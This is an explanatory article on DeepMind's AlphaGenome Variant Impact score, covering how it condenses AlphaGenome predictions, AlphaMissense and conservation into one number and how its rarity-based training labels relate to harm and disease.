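# The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score for ranking human DNA variants

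## Why researchers need to rank DNA variants

The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score ranks changes in human DNA by how strongly they are likely to affect biology. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 8 September 2026 together with AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of predicted effects for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. Sequencing the DNA of a patient with an unexplained disease turns up far more differences from the standard human sequence than any laboratory can study, and most of them are harmless. Geneticists use scores of this kind to narrow the list and choose which differences to study first.

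### What a variant is and how it can matter

DNA consists of two chains of chemical units. Each unit carries one of four bases, written as A, C, G or T. G always pairs with C and A with T, so the letters of one chain describe both. In *AlphaGenome Atlas*, Kohli and Avsec (2026) put the human genome at about 3 billion base pairs, of which about 2% code for proteins. Geneticists call that 2% coding DNA and the rest non-coding DNA.

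A variant is a difference between a DNA sequence and the reference human genome, the standard sequence researchers use for comparison. In a single-nucleotide variant (SNV), one letter replaces another. An indel is a short insertion or deletion of letters.

Variants in coding DNA are easier to interpret than other variants. A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into RNA and then translating the RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. An SNV can swap one amino acid for another (a missense variant), turn a triplet into a stop signal that cuts the protein short, or leave the protein unchanged, since several triplets can stand for the same amino acid. An indel whose length is not a multiple of three shifts every triplet after it. Because a researcher who knows the changed letter can work out the changed protein, Switzerland Omics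 (2026), in a technical review of the Atlas, calls coding variants "comparatively tractable". It is harder to determine whether the changed protein still works.

Non-coding DNA has no such table of triplets, and a letter there can act in several ways. For example, it can affect splicing, in which the cell cuts pieces out of the copied RNA and joins the rest before making a protein. The cell cuts at short sequences called splice sites, and a variant can destroy one or create a new one. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of damage in human arteries. A variant in the gene *DLG1* makes cells skip a whole segment of the RNA, and a variant in *COL6A2* creates a new splice site while disrupting the old one.

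Other variants change gene expression, the amount of RNA the cell makes from a gene. Proteins called transcription factors turn genes on or off by attaching to short, characteristic DNA sequences called motifs. *A DNA language model based on multispecies alignment* (Benegas, Albors and colleagues, 2025) describes an SNV near the start of the *F7* gene that disrupts this attachment and causes a severe shortage of factor VII, a blood-clotting protein. Cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed around proteins, and transcription factors attach mostly where it is open. A variant can open or close a stretch of DNA, which changes its chromatin accessibility.

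The gene that a variant affects may be far away from it. Benegas and colleagues also describe an SNV in an enhancer, a piece of non-coding DNA that boosts a gene's activity from a distance. This enhancer controls the gene *SHH* from a million base pairs away, and people with the variant can be born with extra fingers or toes. A researcher could not identify *SHH* from the letters around the variant. Regulatory effects can also be hard to find because they may occur in only one type of cell.

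### Nine billion possible changes

Each of the roughly 3 billion positions in the genome can change to any of three other letters, which gives about 9 billion possible SNVs. Possible indels can't all be listed, because an insertion can be any sequence of any length. *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Atlas team scored only indels that people are known to carry, more than 100 million of them from population databases such as the UK Biobank.

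No laboratory could test every SNV. According to Switzerland Omics, one of the Atlas team's experiments covered 796 variants within 265 letters of a single gene, in five cell lines, and measured only splicing. At that rate, testing the full set of SNVs would take more than 11 million such experiments, which still would not measure gene expression or cover most of the body's cell types.

Larger experiments exist, but they have drawbacks. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers attach thousands of DNA fragments to a marker gene and measure how active each fragment makes the gene. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues point out in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that this takes the fragments out of their natural chromatin. Editing the DNA in place avoids this problem but works only at a limited set of sites and in cells that tolerate the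 procedure. Researchers can also study a variant without an experiment by comparing gene expression in people who do and do not carry it. However, neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so it is often unclear which one is responsible, and rare variants have too few carriers for a comparison.

Rare variants are the ones that matter in diagnosing rare disease. Goodfire, an AI company that works on explaining variant predictions, notes that many known variants are unique to one patient and that genetic diagnosis is often inconclusive. A counsellor can look up a patient's variants in ClinVar, a public database of clinical judgements, but a variant that nobody has seen before will not be there. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes the task as finding a few causal variants among thousands of candidates. Those candidates lie in both coding and non-coding DNA, so a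 useful ranking has to score variants that damage a protein and variants that weaken an enhancer on the same scale.

### Earlier ways to rank variants

Researchers were looking up ready-made computer predictions for variants long before the Atlas. The simplest use conservation, which is how little a DNA position has changed across species during evolution. If a letter is the same in a hundred vertebrates, changing it probably did harm. Two widely used scores are phyloP, which is calculated for each position by itself, and phastCons, which also takes neighboring positions into account. Both cover the whole genome, coding and non-coding. But they give every change at a position the same score, even when the effects differ. In the triplet TAC, for example, replacing the C with a T leaves the amino acid unchanged, while replacing it with an A ends the protein there.

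CADD (Combined Annotation Dependent Depletion) combines conservation with many other kinds of annotation into one estimate of harm for any SNV. It does well on missense variants. It did less well on regulatory variants when Benegas and colleagues tested it on a mix of variants that cause inherited disorders and common variants, which are mostly harmless. In several categories, the very top of CADD's ranking was mostly false positives, which is a serious fault because people mainly use the top of the list.

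SpliceAI, by contrast, predicts only whether a variant will create or destroy a splice site, so a variant that damages a protein or silences an enhancer without affecting splicing will not stand out. According to Avsec and colleagues, it uses at most 10,000 letters of DNA sequence and does not predict which splice sites the cell will join together. The downloadable scores in *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* are narrower still, covering only variants inside genes and within 50 letters of a splice site.

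The GPN models (short for genomic pretrained network) apply the technique behind chatbots to DNA. The first version learned the small genome of a weed, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Its successor for humans, GPN-MSA, learned from an alignment of 100 vertebrate genomes. During training, Benegas and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in a window of 128 and had the model predict them from the surrounding letters and from the same stretch in other species. To score a variant they hide its position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

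score = log [ P(variant letter) / P(reference letter) ]

A strongly negative score means the new letter would be very surprising at that position, which suggests the change is harmful. Unlike a conservation score, this score differs between the three possible changes at a position.

In tests by its own developers, GPN-MSA was the best overall at identifying disease-causing regulatory variants, but it fell behind CADD on variants at splice sites. On missense variants, GPN-MSA led when the harmless examples were common variants and came marginally behind CADD when they were variants that ClinVar lists as benign. Benegas and colleagues leave open how well it separates harmful rare variants from harmless rare ones, which is what a diagnostic laboratory most needs. The journal accepted their paper in November 2024, so these results apply to the CADD and GPN models of that time.

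The same group published GPN-MSA scores for all of the roughly 9 billion possible SNVs well before the Atlas appeared in September 2026. But the genome-wide tools didn't explain what a variant does. A high CADD or GPN-MSA score marks a non-coding variant as suspicious, but the researcher still has to guess which gene it affects, in which tissue, and how. Without such a guess, it is hard to design an experiment.

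### AlphaGenome, AlphaMissense and the Atlas

AlphaGenome is a DeepMind model that predicts molecular measurements from DNA sequence. DeepMind announced it in June 2025, in Avsec and Latysheva (2025), *AlphaGenome*, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026. The model takes in about a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of 5,930 laboratory measurements on human cells and tissues, including gene expression, splicing, chromatin accessibility and transcription-factor binding. To predict a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compares the results. For one cancer-causing insertion found in leukaemia patients, the model predicted higher expression of *TAL1*, a gene 7,500 base pairs away. Earlier models could either take in a long stretch of DNA or predict in fine detail, but AlphaGenome does both. Avsec and colleagues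 found that it matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

AlphaMissense, an older DeepMind model with a much narrower scope, uses evolutionary and structural information to estimate whether a missense variant, which swaps one amino acid for another, is likely to harm the protein. It does not score variants outside coding DNA. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cautions that a high score does not distinguish a protein that has stopped working from one that has become overactive. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that "AlphaMissense looks at proteins," whereas AlphaGenome deals with the regulatory part of the genome.

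AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of the AlphaGenome model's predictions for every possible SNV. It holds about 27,000 predictions per variant on average, a petabyte in all. DeepMind computed them in advance for practical reasons. According to 文 (2026), in *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响*, a report in *China Science Daily*, about 9,000 researchers had already obtained AlphaGenome predictions through a programming interface, but this required writing code. In the same report, computational biologists Mafalda Dias and Jonathan Frazer say that running such a model across a whole genome is impractical for most people, and that rare-disease researchers have usually relied on lighter models.

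But nobody can read 27,000 predictions for each of several thousand candidates. DeepMind's product manager Dhavi Hariharan said that users of the interface kept asking for one simple score to show whether a variant deserved a closer look. The AVI score, created in response, comes from a separate, small model that combines a summary of AlphaGenome's predictions with AlphaMissense and a few other annotations, including conservation. A variant may therefore score high more because of AlphaMissense or conservation than because AlphaGenome predicts a large effect.

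The release of 8 September 2026 had four parts:

- the molecular predictions themselves, which span hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues;
- an AVI score for each variant;
- feature attributions, which divide each AVI score among the inputs behind it, such as splicing or conservation;
- a catalogue of more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs and their locations in the genome.

The table of AVI scores is 88.5 gigabytes, so a research group can download it and attach a score to every SNV in its own data. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* restrict the Atlas scores to non-commercial research and forbid using them to train other machine-learning models or make clinical decisions.

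On 11 November 2026, DeepMind announced a successor to AlphaGenome in *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). The new model was also trained on measurements from single cells, and it is better at telling closely related cell types apart, a known weakness of the first version. The FAQs now recommend it for new analyses. The September AVI scores come from the first AlphaGenome, and one of their inputs summarises predictions of PRO-cap, a laboratory method that maps where the copying of DNA into RNA begins. DeepMind could not simply recalculate the scores with the second model, because the FAQs still direct users to AlphaGenome 1 for PRO-cap.

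## How thousands of predictions become eighteen inputs

The model that produces the AVI score takes eighteen numbers per variant as input, and no DNA sequence. Ten of these numbers summarise AlphaGenome's predictions. To get those ten, DeepMind's researchers first turn the predictions into about 27,000 separate scores per variant, then merge the scores by type of experiment.

Avsec and colleagues illustrate this with an SNV at position 36,201,698 on chromosome 22, where some people have a C and the reference genome has an A. They use this SNV because it was already known that people with the C tend to make less RNA from the gene *APOL4*.

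### From two predictions to one difference

AlphaGenome runs twice on the roughly one million letters around this position, once with the A and once with the C. Each run produces thousands of tracks. A track is a row of values along the DNA that predicts the result of one experiment in one kind of cell or tissue, such as RNA-seq (which measures how much RNA comes from each stretch of DNA) in the colon. Tracks for RNA-seq and chromatin accessibility have a value for every letter. Tracks for transcription factors and for histones (the proteins DNA wraps around) have one value for every 128 letters.

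AlphaGenome learned from measurements along the human and mouse reference genomes, so its estimate for an altered sequence is an extrapolation. To make these estimates more reliable, Avsec and colleagues trained a second, "student" model to reproduce the predictions of a group of earlier models on randomly mutated DNA. When they left out the mutations, the student got worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression. The student takes less than a second per variant on one Nvidia H100 chip. At a full second each, scoring all 9 billion SNVs on one chip would take about 285 years.

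The next step is to reduce each pair of tracks to one number. Google DeepMind's guide *How variant scoring works* gives the formulas. The guide now covers AlphaGenome 2, but the Atlas comes from the first model, so details such as window width may differ. The general method matches the one in Avsec and colleagues' paper.

For gene expression, the software averages the predicted RNA over a gene's exons, the segments that remain after splicing, and compares the two averages:

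score = log(mean for altered sequence + 0.001) − log(mean for reference + 0.001)

The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means less RNA. For *APOL4* in the colon, the score is −1.52. If the logarithm is natural, as the notation suggests, the C cuts the predicted RNA to about 22% of its reference level.

For chromatin accessibility, the software adds up the signal in the 501 letters centred on the variant:

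score = log₂ [(sum for altered sequence + 1) / (sum for reference + 1)]

This formula already discards some information. If a variant moves an open patch of DNA fifty letters to one side, the total in the window barely changes and the score stays near zero. Changes outside the window do not count. For the leukaemia insertion near *TAL1*, AlphaGenome predicted more activating histone marks at the insertion and fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, some 7,500 letters away. The window for histone marks is 2,001 letters wide, so it reaches only 1,000 letters to each side and excludes the change at the gene. The RNA-seq score can still reflect the effect on the gene, because it covers genes throughout the million letters.

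Splicing scores measure the size of a predicted change without its direction. One of them is the largest change anywhere in the gene in the predicted probability that a letter is a splice site. A variant that destroys a strong splice site can therefore get the same score as one that creates a strong site.

### From 27,000 scores to ten features

Each variant gets far more scores than AlphaGenome has human tracks (5,930), partly because a single RNA-seq track gives a separate score for every gene in range. Another reason, according to Switzerland Omics, is that some 12,000 of the scores are active-allele scores, which record the stronger of the two predicted signals rather than the change between them.

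Researchers might want the active-allele scores because they can differ between sites where the formula gives the same result. In an invented example, the accessibility signal falls from 399 to 99 at one site and from 3 to 0 at another. The formula gives −2 for both, although the first site is wide open in the reference sequence and the second is almost closed. Their active-allele scores are 399 and 3.

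The merging step reduces these scores to one number for each of ten types of prediction. These numbers are features, the usual word for the inputs of a machine-learning model. The areas and signs in the table describe the individual scores before merging.

| Feature | What it measures | Area compared | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq | Open DNA, located by an enzyme that cuts it | 501 letters around the variant | Kept |
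| ATAC-seq | Open DNA, located by an enzyme that inserts tags | 501 letters around the variant | Kept |
| Transcription-factor ChIP-seq | Where a given transcription factor attaches | 501 letters around the variant | Kept |
| Histone ChIP-seq | Chemical marks on histones | 2,001 letters around the variant | Kept |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies begin, and how many there are | 501 letters around the variant | Kept |
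| PRO-cap | Where cells are starting new RNA copies | Not in the AlphaGenome 2 guide | Not in the guide |
| RNA-seq | The amount of RNA from a gene | The gene's exons | Kept |
| Polyadenylation | Which of several possible end points the RNA has | 400-letter windows at the end points | Lost |
| Splicing | Where the cell cuts RNA and which pieces it joins | The gene, or its main splice sites | Lost |
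| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA lie close together in the nucleus | A million letters around the variant | Lost |

The ten features come from AlphaGenome's eleven types of output. Three of the outputs concern splicing and share one feature. Another feature covers polyadenylation, in which the cell cuts the end of an RNA copy and adds a tail of A's. AlphaGenome has no separate output for this, so its developers work it out from the RNA-seq predictions.

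DeepMind has published a method for merging the splicing scores. As Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* explains, the merged score combines changes in three things: the probability that a letter is a splice site, how often the cell uses each site, and which sites it joins together. The Google DeepMind FAQs recommend taking the largest absolute score of each kind and dividing the last by five. Avsec and colleagues add the parts together, which gives:

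merged splicing = max |site| + max |usage| + max |junction| / 5

The first two parts are differences between probabilities or fractions, so neither can exceed 1. The junction part is a difference between logarithms and has no upper limit, which is probably why it is divided. The Atlas offers merged splicing scores as a separate 20.6-gigabyte download, and these are the most likely splicing input for the AVI model.

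The rule for the other nine features is less clear. Switzerland Omics lists the features without saying whether each is a maximum, an average or something else, and DeepMind's scoring guide covers only the individual scores. A maximum preserves an effect that occurs in only one tissue, but one bad prediction among hundreds can inflate it. An average is steadier but dilutes effects limited to a few tissues. For example, if one track out of 300 changes by 1.2 and the rest don't change, the average is 0.004.

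It is also unclear whether the AVI model can tell an increase from a decrease. It can't for splicing, polyadenylation and contact maps, because those scores have no sign. The other features are probably magnitudes too. According to Switzerland Omics, the weights that the model generates for each variant cannot be negative. If the RNA-seq feature kept its sign, those weights would raise the score of a variant that increases expression and lower the score of one that silences a gene. That would be a strange way to measure impact, because the *F7* variant causes disease by reducing expression. This is an inference from the design, however, and it doesn't account for the model's separate set of fixed weights.

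### What the merging hides

The following example is invented. It shows RNA-seq scores for three variants, each affecting one gene in four tissues.

| Variant | Liver | Heart | Brain | Blood | Largest absolute value | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Variant A lowers expression in the liver, and variant B raises it in the brain. They have the same feature value whether the rule is an average or a maximum, although a doctor investigating a liver disease would care about A and probably not about B. Variant C, which lowers expression everywhere, stands out from A and B under an average but has the same value as them under a maximum.

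The same thing happens within a single tissue. All transcription factors share one feature, so losing the binding of one factor can look the same as losing the binding of another with a quite different function. Histone marks associated with active genes share a feature with those associated with silent genes, so if the features are magnitudes, variants that add either kind of mark can have the same histone value. The RNA-seq feature does not identify the gene, so a variant that halves the expression of a gene people can live without may have the same value as one that halves the expression of a vital gene.

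Pooling tissues can also help. Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on reporter experiments that measured the effects of changing individual letters in short pieces of regulatory DNA. Accessibility predictions for the matching cell type had a correlation of 0.57 with the measurements. A simple statistical model using accessibility predictions for all cell types reached 0.63, so predictions for other cell types also held useful information. But that model could weight each track separately, which a fixed maximum or average cannot do, so the result supports using many tissues more than it supports any particular way of merging them.

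There is better evidence for keeping the types of experiment separate. In another test, Avsec and colleagues tried to distinguish variants that change a gene's expression from other variants at similar distances from the gene. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome's predictions alone scored 0.68, and a model trained on its scores from several types of experiment scored 0.75. That model did better with all the types than with RNA-seq scores alone. The predicted effects on accessibility or transcription-factor binding evidently add information that the expression prediction misses, and the AVI model can use it because these effects remain separate inputs.

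The unmerged scores are still in the Atlas. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a software guide from a research group at Harvard Medical School, describes a lookup tool that takes one SNV and lists the tracks with the largest effects, twenty for each type of score by default. A second tool covers every possible SNV in a region of up to 10,000 letters. A researcher could tell variants A and B apart by looking up each one with the first tool. But both tools return only the AVI score unless the user asks for something else, so a user can easily miss the tissue information.

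### The eight other inputs

AlphaGenome does not predict whether a changed protein still works, and it does not compare the human sequence with those of other species. Eight further inputs fill those gaps and mark insertions and deletions:

- the AlphaMissense score for missense variants;
- a flag for variants that create an early stop signal or shift the reading of the triplets (a frameshift);
- a flag for variants that destroy the signal where translation into protein starts;
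- a flag for variants that destroy the signal where translation stops;
- PhastCons 470-way, a conservation measure based on an alignment of 470 genomes;
- a conservation measure from the Zoonomia project's alignment of 241 mammal genomes;
- a flag for insertions;
- a flag for deletions.

The three protein flags come from the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program that determines how a variant changes the triplets of known genes. They cover protein damage that AlphaMissense misses because it scores only missense variants. A frameshift requires an insertion or deletion, so for an SNV the first flag can only mean an early stop.

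Insertions and deletions also need an extra step before AlphaGenome's predictions can be compared, because the altered sequence differs in length from the reference. According to the Google DeepMind scoring guide, the software lines up the altered track with the reference track, represents inserted letters by their highest predicted signal, and gives deleted letters a signal of zero.

For most SNVs, which lie outside coding DNA, only twelve of the eighteen inputs are informative: the ten AlphaGenome features and the two conservation measures. Both indel flags are zero for every SNV, and AlphaMissense and the protein flags provide no information outside coding DNA. The conservation measures are the same for all three possible SNVs at a position, so any difference between those SNVs' AVI scores in non-coding DNA must come from AlphaGenome. When SNVs are at different positions, conservation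 can account for much of the difference in their scores.

Google DeepMind's launch announcement describes the score as "condensing both models' predictions into a single number", meaning AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. Those two models supply eleven of the eighteen inputs. The description leaves out both conservation measures and all five flags, although a figure caption on the same page lists conservation among the contributions to the score. Zitnik Lab's guide repeats the two-model description.

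The omission could lead a geneticist to count some of the same evidence twice when assessing a non-coding variant. Someone who knows only the short description might see a high AVI score, find that the position is also highly conserved, and treat the conservation as independent confirmation, even though it already contributed to the score.

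## What the score means by impact

DeepMind's researchers trained the AVI model to tell variants that are rare in the population from more common ones. They used rarity as a stand-in for harm, rather than training the model to tell disease-causing variants from harmless ones. A variant gets a high score when its eighteen inputs look like those of rare variants.

Clinical labels would have provided few examples to learn from outside coding DNA. In *varCADD* (2025), Nazaretyan, Rentzsch and Kircher found 261,148 short variants that ClinVar's June 2025 release listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, meaning that clinical experts judge them to cause disease. Of these, 97% were in coding DNA or at the main splice sites. But the same researchers had frequencies for about 590 million variants across the whole genome.

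### Why rarity carries information about harm

The argument for using rarity has four steps:

1. Some variants reduce the number of children their carriers have, for example by causing early death or infertility.
2. Fewer people inherit such a variant in each generation, so it stays rare or disappears. Biologists call this purifying selection.
3. The frequency of a harmless variant drifts up and down by chance, and some harmless variants become common.
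4. A group of rare variants should therefore contain a larger share of harmful ones than a group of common variants.

A high frequency is good evidence that a variant does no serious harm, but rarity is much weaker evidence of harm, because harmless variants that arose recently are also rare. Whiffin, Minikel and colleagues (2017), in *Using high-resolution variant frequencies to empower clinical genome interpretation*, call rarity necessary but not sufficient for a variant to be pathogenic.

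Population data support the argument. The Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD) pools DNA sequences from many studies. In 2021, Gudmundsson, Singer‐Berk and colleagues reported in *Variant interpretation using population databases* that gnomAD contained less than 4% of all possible SNVs that create an early stop signal. It contained just under 12% of possible SNVs that leave the protein unchanged, even excluding the sites that mutate most easily. Selection has evidently removed many of the early-stop variants.

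A single variant's frequency is a weak guide to its impact. Nazaretyan and colleagues compared the frequencies of about 3.3 million gnomAD variants with their CADD scores and found a correlation of only −0.116, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is a rough test, because CADD scores are also predictions.

### How the labels work

The AVI labels come from version 4.1 of gnomAD and use FAF95_GRPMAX, a cautious estimate of a variant's frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. An ordinary allele frequency is the number of copies of a variant divided by the number of chromosomes examined, which can be far too high or too low by chance when there are few copies.

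Whiffin and colleagues devised the "filtering allele frequency" (the FAF in the name) to allow for chance. It is the highest true frequency at which the probability of seeing at least the observed number of copies is no more than 5%. For example, a variant with a true frequency of 0.0001 has a 95% chance of appearing 15 times or fewer in 100,000 chromosomes. If researchers count 16 copies, the observed frequency is 0.00016 and the filtering allele frequency is about 0.0001.

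The calculation is repeated for each genetic ancestry group, and the highest result is the group maximum (GRPMAX). gnomAD (2023) explains that a group's history can make a variant much more common there than in the database as a whole, and that a high frequency in one group can be enough to rule the variant out as a cause of disease. Posts in *gnomAD v4*, a thread on the database's forum, indicate that the maximum leaves out groups that gnomAD classes as bottlenecked, meaning they descend from a small number of people. In these groups, even a harmful variant can become common by chance.

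According to Switzerland Omics, the AVI training set has two classes:

- **Proxy-impactful:** variants with a filtering frequency below 0.001, or 0.1%.
- **Proxy-neutral:** variants with a filtering frequency from 0.001 up to 0.999.

Above 0.999, nearly everyone carries the variant, and it is the reference genome that has the unusual letter.

Variants near the cut-off can end up in the rare class because of small samples. In *Difference between popmax in the VCF and popmax/GrpmaxFAF in the website*, gnomAD user dhtran asked about a variant with 2 copies in 846 chromosomes from one group and 22 in 15,422 from another. The ordinary frequencies, 0.24% and 0.14%, are both above the AVI cut-off, but the filtering frequencies are about 0.04% and 0.097%, both below it. On these counts, which come from an older version of gnomAD, the variant would be proxy-impactful.

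To count as neutral, a variant needs to appear on about 118 chromosomes in a group of 100,000 (0.12%), or on 6 in a group of 2,000 (0.3%). Harmless variants from populations with few people sampled are therefore more likely to be mislabeled. Version 4 of gnomAD added more than 400,000 people from the UK Biobank, and Nazaretyan and colleagues note that over 94% of the people sequenced there have European ancestry.

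It is unclear how the training set treats the rarest variants. According to a gnomAD reply in *gnomAD v4*, the filtering frequency tends to be zero when there are few copies of a variant, and the database then records it as missing. If DeepMind dropped variants with missing values, the proxy-impactful class would lose many of the variants that selection has kept rarest.

### What the matching removes

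Some kinds of variant are rare for reasons unrelated to harm. DeepMind's researchers balanced the two classes to remove two such confounders.

For SNVs, the confounder is the mutation rate. A C followed by a G changes to T unusually easily, so the same change arises independently in many families. According to Gudmundsson and colleagues, gnomAD contained 85% of all possible changes of this kind that leave the protein the same. In Nazaretyan and colleagues' data, C-to-T changes made up 40.1% of the more common variants but only 29.8% of those seen once. A model trained on unmatched data could learn to recognise easily mutated sites and rank them as harmless. The AVI model could still do this indirectly, even though it does not read the DNA letters, because sites that mutate often tend to be less conserved.

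The solution is to match SNVs by the changed letter and its two neighbours. There are six kinds of change, since a change on one DNA chain implies the complementary change on the other. With four possible letters on each side, that gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 contexts. Rare SNVs are compared with common SNVs in the same context, so the label cannot be inferred from the context.

The researchers matched indels of up to 10 letters by length. Longer indels arise less often, and they probably cause larger changes in AlphaGenome's predictions. Without matching, the model could associate large predicted effects with rarity simply because of indel length.

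Matching may matter less than it seems, because Nazaretyan and colleagues also trained models on unmatched data, and those models gave little weight to the letters involved or the length of the indel. But mutation rates vary across much longer stretches of DNA, and three-letter matching cannot correct for that variation.

### If most rare variants are harmless

Gudmundsson and colleagues estimate that each person carries about 200 coding variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Most people do not have a severe genetic disease, so the great majority of these variants must do little harm on their own. Most variants labelled proxy-impactful are therefore probably harmless. This seems like a serious problem for the training data.

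A ranking can survive such errors. Take a group of variants with similar inputs, and let *h* be the share that is harmful. Suppose a harmful variant is rare with probability *a*, and a harmless one with a lower probability *b*. Then:

P(rare) = *ah* + *b*(1 − *h*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*h*

Since *a* is larger than *b*, P(rare) rises with *h*. A model that correctly ranks groups by how likely their variants are to be rare also ranks them by their share of harmful variants.

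Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of harmful variants and 90% of harmless ones are rare, and that 2% of all variants are harmful. The last column shows a variant's chance of being rare after researchers sample the training data so that half the variants are rare and half are common.

| Harmful share of the group | Chance of being rare | Chance after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 49% |
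| 10% | 90.9% | 52% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 65% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 85% |

The values rank the groups correctly, but they are not probabilities of harm. A group with no harmful variants gets 49%. In this example, about 98% of the variants labelled proxy-impactful are harmless. The model can still learn from the labels because harmful variants make up a share of the rare class about eleven times as large as their share of the common class.

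The argument fails if *b* differs between groups. Suppose that 95% of harmless variants in one part of the genome are rare, perhaps because mutations are less frequent there or because sequencing errors look like rare variants. A group of only harmless variants from that region would rank above an ordinary group in which half the variants are harmful, because 95% of its variants would be rare, compared with 94.5% in the ordinary group.

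It also fails if *a* differs between groups, which can happen because some kinds of harm barely affect reproduction. If only 91% of the variants behind a late-onset disease are rare, a variant from a group in which half cause that disease has a 90.5% chance of being rare. That is lower than the 90.9% chance for a variant from a group in which only 10% cause a severe childhood disease. If *a* and *b* were equal, the labels would contain no information about harm.

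Nazaretyan and colleagues tested nearly the same labels. They used the same 0.1% cut-off, but with ordinary allele frequencies and CADD's much larger set of inputs. Their best model trained on rare and common variants scored 0.991 at separating pathogenic from benign ClinVar variants, compared with 0.986 for CADD, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their model also used counts of nearby variants, which the AVI model does not use.

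This is good evidence that noisy frequency labels can work for coding variants, which dominate ClinVar's pathogenic list. The evidence for regulatory variants is much weaker. All the models tested, including CADD, did little better than chance on variants whose regulatory effects had been measured in reporter assays.

### How CADD's labels differ

CADD also learns from proxies for harm, but its proxies reflect selection over a much longer period. Rentzsch, Witten and colleagues (2018) describe its neutral class in *CADD* as about 15 million SNVs and 1.8 million indels that arose after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. At least 95% of human chromosomes now carry each of these variants, so they have survived a very long period of selection. The other class consists of simulated mutations, which have never been exposed to selection.

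CADD's labels are noisy too. Rentzsch and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown proportion of the simulated mutations are neutral, and Nazaretyan and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% to 95% of them are.

The AVI model compares two sets of real variants, so it does not depend on how realistic a simulation is. But its rare class contains only variants found in living people. A mutation that always kills an embryo could appear among CADD's simulated mutations but would be absent from gnomAD, so the AVI model has to score it by its resemblance to less damaging variants.

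The choice of labels also affects which inputs are useful. Nazaretyan and colleagues found that models trained on variants in living people relied less on conservation and more on signs of regulatory activity than CADD did. They suggest that these variants are more recent and so have been through fewer generations of selection. That may suit the AVI model, since ten of its eighteen inputs describe gene regulation.

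### Where selection is a poor guide

The AVI model does not take a variant's own frequency as an input, so one misleading label has little effect on that variant's score. For example, two copies of the sickle-cell variant cause a serious disease, but one copy protects against malaria, and the variant is common in parts of Africa. It would therefore be labeled proxy-neutral, but its score depends on what the model has learned from millions of other variants. Misleading labels are a larger problem when selection has little effect on a whole class of similar variants.

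**Late-onset disease.** A variant that causes illness after people have had their children can become common. The *APOE* variant best known for raising the risk of Alzheimer's disease has a frequency far above the 0.1% cut-off. According to Gudmundsson and colleagues, gnomAD excludes people known to have severe childhood diseases, but most of its data come from studies of common adult diseases such as type 2 diabetes. Variants that cause adult disease are therefore less likely to be missing from it.

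**Recessive variants** cause disease only in people with two damaged copies of a gene. If a variant has a frequency of 0.1%, about one person in 500 carries a single copy, but only about one in a million has two, so selection rarely acts against it. Whiffin and colleagues consider primary ciliary dyskinesia, a recessive disease that affects up to 1 in 10,000 people. If a single variant caused every case, its frequency could be as high as 1% (0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000), which is ten times the AVI cut-off. In reality many variants cause the disease, and the most common one in published cases had a frequency of about 0.05%, low enough for the proxy-impactful class.

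For severe dominant diseases, where one copy is enough, the cut-off is too generous. Whiffin and colleagues work through hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart disease that affects 1 in 500 people. They assume that no variant explains more than 2% of cases and that half of carriers become ill. The highest plausible frequency for a causal variant is then:

1/500 × 1/2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00004

The first 1/2 accounts for each person having two copies of the chromosome. A variant with a frequency of 0.0005 is more than ten times too common to cause this disease, but it still counts as proxy-impactful. Switzerland Omics calls the single cut-off "pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary", but notes that studies of rare variants often use similar ones.

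Some variants that disable the gene *PCSK9* lower cholesterol and protect against heart disease. Two of these variants create early stop signals and are common enough among people of African ancestry to count as proxy-neutral. But most variants that create early stop signals are harmful, so it makes sense for the model to score them highly. A variant that benefits its carriers can therefore get a high score.

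Nazaretyan and colleagues write that variants affecting traits such as height and eye colour may be more common because selection on them is weaker. A variant could greatly change the expression of a pigment gene without affecting how many children people have. If many regulatory variants are like this, the model will learn to give large regulatory effects less weight. That helps when looking for the cause of a severe disease, but it is unhelpful for studying a trait like eye colour.

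### Impact, harm and disease

Google DeepMind calls the AVI score "a single number describing the impact for each genetic variant". In ordinary English, "impact" could mean any of the first three things in this table.

| Term | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular effect size | How much a variant changes something in a cell, such as the RNA from a gene | Laboratory measurements |
| Deleteriousness | How much a variant reduces its carriers' reproduction | Patterns of variation within and between species |
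| Pathogenicity | Whether a variant causes a particular disease | Expert assessment of patients, families, experiments and frequencies |
| Impact, as the AVI score measures it | How strongly a variant's inputs resemble those of rare variants | The AVI model's output |

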